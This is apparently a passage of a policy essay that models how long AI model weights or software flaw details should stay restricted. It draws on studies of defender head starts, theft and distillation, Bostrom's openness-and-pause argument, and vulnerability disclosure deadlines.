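| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build its successors | about 12% | 92% |
| 30 days | the US review of covered models | 25% | 84% |
| 90 days | the review in the May draft of the US order | 75% | 60% |
| one year | a patent secrecy order before renewal | 3 times as long | 12.5% |
| ten years | default classification | 30 times as long | about one in a billion |

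With the same harm, benefit and cost as before, the formula gives eight months. The three shortest periods are well below that. This is not necessarily a fault, because they are meant to give people time to test a model or get used to it rather than to keep it from attackers.

A ten-year restriction is 15 times too long. With L at four months, it would be justified only if the net benefit started at about a billion times the running cost. With the original net benefit and running cost, ten years would be right if L were five years. The default therefore suits secrets that rivals need several years to match, which may include a manufacturing process for a weapon but not the weights of a leading AI model.

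The halving assumption is crude because it makes an open equivalent as likely to appear in the tenth month as in the first, if none has appeared before then. Real catch-up times vary less than this implies. If everybody knew that an equivalent would arrive after exactly four months, the restriction should end at four months rather than eight. The extra four months allow for the possibility that open developers are slow.

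### Giving defenders a head start

A limited release gives up less of the model's benefit, because some defenders can use it during the restriction. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long this head start for defenders should last, treating security as a race. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the repair. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

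When attackers and defenders got the same model, attacks became about a quarter more frequent as that model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, because attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders. Defenders gained a lead when they got a model first, but not when it was withheld from everybody. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 84 days with one flaw to repair and 168 days with two. The best head start was shorter when delay had greater downsides.

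Landolt and colleagues warn that their result supports a strategy, not a precise number of days. They had to set the penalty for delay themselves, and their estimates of how often each step succeeds came from a language model playing five kinds of security expert. Their calculation also leaves out competing developers. A 168-day head start from 7 April would have run until 22 September, more than five weeks after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. That model came close to Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits.

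### Theft, and who is really delayed

Attackers can also get an equivalent model through theft or leaks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds up the rates at which attackers could get a substitute by each route, including theft, distillation and foreign releases. Suppose open developers alone would give L = 6 and theft alone L = 12. Together they give L = 4, which shortens the best period from 12 months to eight.

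That sum treats a stolen model as available to everybody, but a thief is unlikely to share the weights with a hospital's security team. Commey therefore asks how long the restriction delays each group. If well-funded attackers get substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do, the restriction gives those attackers an advantage until the defenders get them too. This does not show that publication is better, because less capable criminals, who could not steal or copy a model, may gain more from published weights than anyone else.

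Commey also calculates the chance that selected defenders have their protection in place before attackers get a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. An unlimited head start would hardly do better, because the attackers usually finish first. In this case, a government would gain more by helping defenders work faster than by extending the restriction.

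### Irreversible and uncertain harms

The formula can include attacks that do permanent damage if h includes the monthly chance of such an attack multiplied by all the damage it would ever do. For example, a 1% monthly chance of an attack that does 9,000 units of damage adds 90 to h. With L = 6, this raises the best period from 12 months to 36.

If an attack would do ten times as much harm, the restriction is therefore worth keeping only three times as long, because the chance that it prevents the attack still halves every six months. When the possible damage is enormous, guarding one company's weights for longer is much less useful than preparing defences or making an agreement that also covers other developers.

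A restriction is also easier to undo than a publication, so when h is uncertain, waiting has some extra value because people may learn how large it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that h is 4 and a 10% chance that it is 64. The average is still 10, so the best fixed period is still 12 months, but 12 months is wrong for both values. If h is 4, the harm prevented never exceeds the benefit forgone, so the restriction should never have started. If h is 64, it should last about 32 months. If two months of testing could show which value is correct, the expected gain would roughly double, from 21 units to 43.

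Commey's results show how much depends on guesses like these. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values:

- Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them.
- Giving defenders a head start was best in 31%.
- Keeping the model closed was best in 18%.
- Publishing with minimal restrictions was best in 7%.

These figures are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values assumed. Closed access was best in 32% of combinations when Commey allowed a wider range, and in 8% with a narrower one. If an official presented one such calculation as proof that a model must stay closed, that conclusion would rest mostly on the assumptions.

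### Harm that a delay only postpones

The formula counts h as a gain for every month of delay, which is right if the damage attackers would have done in those months never happens. But suppose a fixed number of unrepaired flaws would let attackers do 100 units of damage whenever they get the model. Delaying their access would then postpone the damage without preventing any of it. If people value a year's postponement at 5% of the damage, each month of delay is worth about 0.4 units. That is far less than the 4 units of benefit forgone each month, so the model should not be restricted at all.

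The restriction would become worthwhile if defenders used the time to repair flaws. If each month's repairs reduced the eventual damage by 10 units, h would be 10 again. The formula should therefore count the harm that the delay prevents altogether, plus a little for postponing the rest. A developer that withholds a model and tells nobody what it can do may be preventing very little harm.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls attempts to stop dangerous models from spreading "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas investment in resilience spreads defences across society. That is a good reason to spend more on defences, but it doesn't rule out a short delay in release.

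### Openness and the chance to pause

So far we have treated L as something the developer can't change. But a leading developer's publications can help its rivals catch up with its next model. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines what this could mean for superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expected more openness to do mostly good in the short and medium term, but he worried mainly about the final stage of development.

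He argued that if every developer had the same algorithms and code, they would be closer together, and the leader could not slow down without losing its lead. He imagined that making an AI system safe took six months of extra work after the rest was finished. In a close race, a team that did this work might lose the lead to a less careful one. The more teams near the front, the more likely at least one would go ahead without safeguards.

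On this view, keeping an algorithmic insight secret can be useful even if the insight does no direct harm, because secrecy preserves the option of a later pause. How long that pause can be depends on the size of the developer's lead. If leading American developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, none of them could take Bostrom's six-month pause alone and expect to stay ahead.

Bostrom also thought the best policy might change over time. If dangerous AI was still far off, most of what a developer published would have spread anyway before it mattered, so the developer could publish early and stop later. The drawback is that if a developer can stop being open, its openness is not a believable promise to share the benefits of AI. He mentioned that OpenAI, then recently founded, had made openness part of its brand. By 2020, OpenAI was keeping GPT-3's weights private.

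His argument applies to some kinds of information much more than others. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else. He saw sharing what a system can do as more mixed, since it helps society prepare but may also encourage rivals to hurry.

Later work has mostly dealt with misuse. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling who gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it hinders good uses along with harmful ones. They want more effort to reduce the damage a capability does once it has spread. Toner reaches a similar conclusion but says her argument is not about AI systems taking control from people. Neither work refutes Bostrom, because someone could agree that hacking tools will spread anyway and still want the leading developer to have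 time to stop.

### Many developers deciding separately

Suppose six open developers are working on an equal model, and each alone would give L = 18 months. Together they give L = 3 months, so the restriction is worth keeping for six months. If one of them didn't publish, L would rise only to 3.6 months, and that developer could reasonably conclude that its restraint achieved little. If three of them held back, L would double to six months, and the restriction would be worth keeping for twelve. All six could therefore publish, even if each would have preferred that everyone wait.

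Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, advise researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", rather than excuse publication on the grounds that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. This is good advice for anyone writing a law or an industry rule, and for a developer that others are likely to copy, as Hugging Face briefly copied OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. It is less useful to a developer whose rivals will publish regardless. If that developer withheld its work, it would give up the benefits of release and pay to maintain the restriction without keeping anybody safe for longer.

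Shevlane and Dafoe account for the chance that attackers would discover the knowledge themselves. They point out that publication most helps people who can use an idea but could not discover it on their own. A state with its own AI laboratories may gain little from a paper, while a smaller group could gain a great deal. Basing the length of a restriction only on the most capable attacker would therefore be a mistake.

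They also warn against copying the periods used for software flaws. A vendor can often repair a program within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Many harmful uses of AI exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to change. A 90-day delay might be enough to repair a browser but do almost nothing to prepare people for voice fraud.

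### Choosing between a date, an event and a renewal

With the original numbers, the best fixed end date produces a total gain of 21 units. A rule that ended the restriction as soon as an openly available equivalent appeared would produce 39, because it would never end the restriction too early or keep it after it had stopped being useful. The restriction would last about 8.7 months on average.

Somebody has to notice the event, though, and each month of delay reduces the advantage by 1.5 units, so an average delay of 12 months would eliminate it. In this formula, the break-even delay always equals the length of the best fixed period, so an event works better than a date if people confirm it, on average, in less time than that period. They also have to confirm it correctly, which is harder when developers tune their models to benchmarks.

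With renewals, somebody checks at intervals whether anyone has matched the model, and the restriction continues only if nobody has. Checking every three months gives a gain of about 37 units before subtracting the burden of the reviews. If a review is as burdensome as a month of restriction, the best interval is just under four months and the gain is about 32 units, still 50% more than with a fixed end date. Reviewers can also consider new evidence about the harm. If nobody has matched the model after a year, that suggests it is harder to copy than people expected, which may be a good reason to renew.

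None of this helps if the reviewer nearly always renews the restriction, as happens with patent secrecy orders, so it should lapse unless somebody makes a fresh case for it. Commey suggests several events that should trigger an early review, including the release of comparable foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, and defenders' failure to put promised protections in place.

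A fixed date is still better when it makes somebody act, as disclosure deadlines do with software vendors. By July 2019, vendors had fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws (about 97%) within Google Project Zero's deadline or a 14-day extension (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team had earlier tried to agree on dates with vendors, but this had not produced the same response. A date is also easier to apply when nobody can see the relevant event, such as when criminals rediscover a flaw and don't announce it.

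Project Zero has since shortened its deadline for much the same reason that a smaller L shortens the period in the formula. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that from November 2026 it publishes details after 90 days even if the flaw isn't fixed. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the 14-day extension and the extra 30 days after a repair. AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and Project Zero now finds so many flaws that negotiating each case was becoming "unmanageable". If nothing else changed, a cut from 90 days to 30 would suit flaws that people rediscover three times as fast.

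There is some evidence of faster rediscovery. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. No fixed period is short enough for every such case, so an end date needs an exception that allows earlier release when circumstances change. Project Zero may publish early if others have already released the details. Anthropic's deadline falls to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

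Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws than minor ones, while Project Zero uses the same deadline for all flaws because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find them. The formula supports a single deadline if severity multiplies the harm, the benefit and the cost equally, since severity then cancels out. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws makes sense if vendors can respond to it by repairing those flaws first.

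Shorter deadlines can also fail if the people fixing the flaws are already overloaded. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". A maintainer who cannot work any faster will miss the earlier date, and attackers will get the details of an unpatched flaw. For systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, Anthropic agrees on a schedule with the vendor instead.

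For a model's weights, a renewable term of three or four months would suit how quickly other models now catch up better than a single long term. The restriction would end early if an open model matched the dangerous ability. For a software flaw, a short fixed deadline with exceptions is usually more practical, because there are too many flaws to review each one repeatedly.
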